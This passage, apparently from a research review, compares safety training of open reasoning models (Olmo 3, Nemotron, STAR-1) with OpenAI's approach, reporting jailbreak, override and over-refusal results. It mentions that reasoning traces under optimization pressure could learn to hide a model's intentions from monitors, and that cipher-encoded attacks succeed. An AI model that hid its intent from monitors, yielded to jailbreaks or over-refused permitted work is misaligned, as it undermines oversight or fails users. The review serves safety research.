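The models responded safely to 96% to 99% of prompts with known jailbreaks, about the same as OpenAI's o4-mini. They did much worse on an internal test based on realistic multi-turn conversations. On requests about non-violent crime, the larger model was safe 69.2% of the time and the smaller one 65.6%, compared with 65.8% for o4-mini. A model can therefore score close to 100% on known jailbreaks and still respond unsafely to about a third of requests about non-violent crime in harder conversations. Open projects mostly report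 results on known jailbreaks.

The two open models were also worse than o4-mini at putting a developer's instructions above a user's. In a test where the user tries to override the system message, the smaller open model kept following the system message 63.9% of the time, compared with 91.7% for o4-mini. A company that adds its own safety rules to the prompt would get less protection from those rules with the open models.

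OpenAI put no direct optimization pressure on either model's traces, because a model under such pressure could learn to hide its intentions. In SARA, by contrast, Zhou and colleagues reward the trace to make it agree with the answer. SARA's traces may identify harm more often, but developers who use them to monitor the model have more reason to doubt them.

The research institute Ai2 went further with *Olmo 3* (2025), releasing the data for fine-tuning, preference training and RL along with the weights. This lets outsiders track how a model's safety changes at each training stage, as Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) did in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. They tested twelve 7B versions, including a chat branch called Instruct and a reasoning branch called Think. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer on two benchmarks.

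| Stage | SORRY-Bench: Instruct | SORRY-Bench: Think | AILuminate: Instruct | AILuminate: Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0 | 39.0 | 35.4 | 35.4 |
| After fine-tuning | 3.0 | 8.9 | 4.8 | 13.8 |
| After RL (final) | 3.9 | 7.6 | 9.8 | 15.3 |

Fine-tuning produced nearly all of the improvement in safety. Preference training raised the unsafe rate of both models, unlike in the safety projects described earlier, probably because those projects built their preference pairs specifically for safety. The reasoning model was less safe than the chat model at each stage, but the two models were trained on different data, so reasoning may not be the cause.

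Jailbreaks remained a weakness for longer. *Olmo 3* reports that its Think model scored 17.6 on WildJailbreak's harmful prompts after fine-tuning and 25.6 in its first finished version, where higher is safer. Version 3.1 reached 71.7. The R1-distilled 32B model scored 13.7 on the same test, although Jiang and colleagues had rated 57.2% of its WildJailbreak responses safe. Ai2's scoring is evidently much stricter, so these figures can't be compared with SafeChain's or STAR-1's.

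Latif and colleagues also propose a low-compute alternative to the RL stage. Their method makes 30 slightly altered copies of a model, scores each copy's responses to 30 prompts, and moves the model's weights towards those of the highest-scoring copies. The prompt includes a safety instruction during training but not during testing, much like OpenAI's specification. The method made one 3B reasoning model safer while largely preserving its mathematics score, but the same judge, Claude Opus 4.8, supplied both the training reward and the final scores.

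NVIDIA's reports show that a commercial developer may use little safety data. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) lists about 2,000 safety examples in a fine-tuning set with 1.5 million conversations and 2 million science examples. The safety prompts came from four named datasets, and some were harmless. STAR-1's 1,000 examples are therefore not unusually few, though NVIDIA mixed its examples into a much larger training run.

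For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA used a pipeline close to the academic ones. It assigns each request one of several response types, then generates a short trace that explains why the request may be unsafe and what limits apply. The answer follows the policy without mentioning it more than necessary, and a moderation classifier removes unsafe responses. With *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a 550-billion-parameter model, NVIDIA released a collection of post-training data and the reward model it had used for RL from human feedback. OpenAI has not released an equivalent reward model for deliberative alignment.

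Open-weight models aren't necessarily unsafe. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) tested several reasoning models on 120 harmful requests and 96 jailbreak prompts. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus gave harmful answers to 7.5% of the plain requests and 2.1% of the jailbreaks, while an updated DeepSeek-R1 did so for 30.0% and 39.6%. The gap between these two open models is larger than many of the gaps between academic datasets.

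### Which of OpenAI's findings hold up elsewhere

Open work supports OpenAI's basic finding that a model can learn to apply safety rules without having them in its prompt. STAR-1 and STAR-S both show this, though on models with much more room to improve than o1 had.

The closest open match to OpenAI's ablation is SInternal's comparison of models before and after RL. As in OpenAI's results, the 14B student was safer on WildJailbreak after STAR-1 fine-tuning and RL together than after either alone, but here RL accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The difference may be due to OpenAI's fine-tuning data being better or more plentiful than STAR-1.

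There is less evidence that a model can become safer and less prone to over-refusal at the same time. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) observes that open fine-tuning and RL methods often cause over-refusal and loss of ability, and that safety can collapse when the template around a prompt changes. It attributes these problems to shortcuts, where a model learns to react to formatting or particular words instead of the request itself. But Beacon made the R1-distilled 7B model both safer and less prone to over-refusal, so this seems possible in a small open model if the training treats harmless prompts separately.

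Reasoning alone doesn't make a model safer. Switching on reasoning raised the rate of unsafe answers in all four Qwen3 models that Latif and colleagues tested, from 31.7% to 40.8% for the 1.7B model and from 18.3% to 20.0% for the 8B model. But in the earlier tests by Ri and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B, which was trained with deliberative alignment, was more likely to refuse with reasoning on. This fits OpenAI's view that a model has to learn how to use its reasoning for safety.

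Generalization to other languages is mostly untested, and the little evidence is discouraging. BlueDot's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"* extended STAR-1 to several languages in a small experiment with a 1.5B model, and found that translating the reasoning traces mattered as well as translating the prompts. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained three open models on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini, which made the models less safe. The training data didn't include o1-mini's reasoning, so this doesn't contradict OpenAI's results, but it suggests that a well-aligned teacher is not enough to make the student model safe.

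The best open evidence on encoded requests comes from Hu and colleagues, whose weighted DPO nearly eliminated successful attacks written in codes and ciphers. Their student models were chat models with at most 8 billion parameters, which may fail to decode a request that o1 would understand. A model that can't decode a harmful request will seem safe, so a fair test would first check that the student can decode harmless messages in the same codes.
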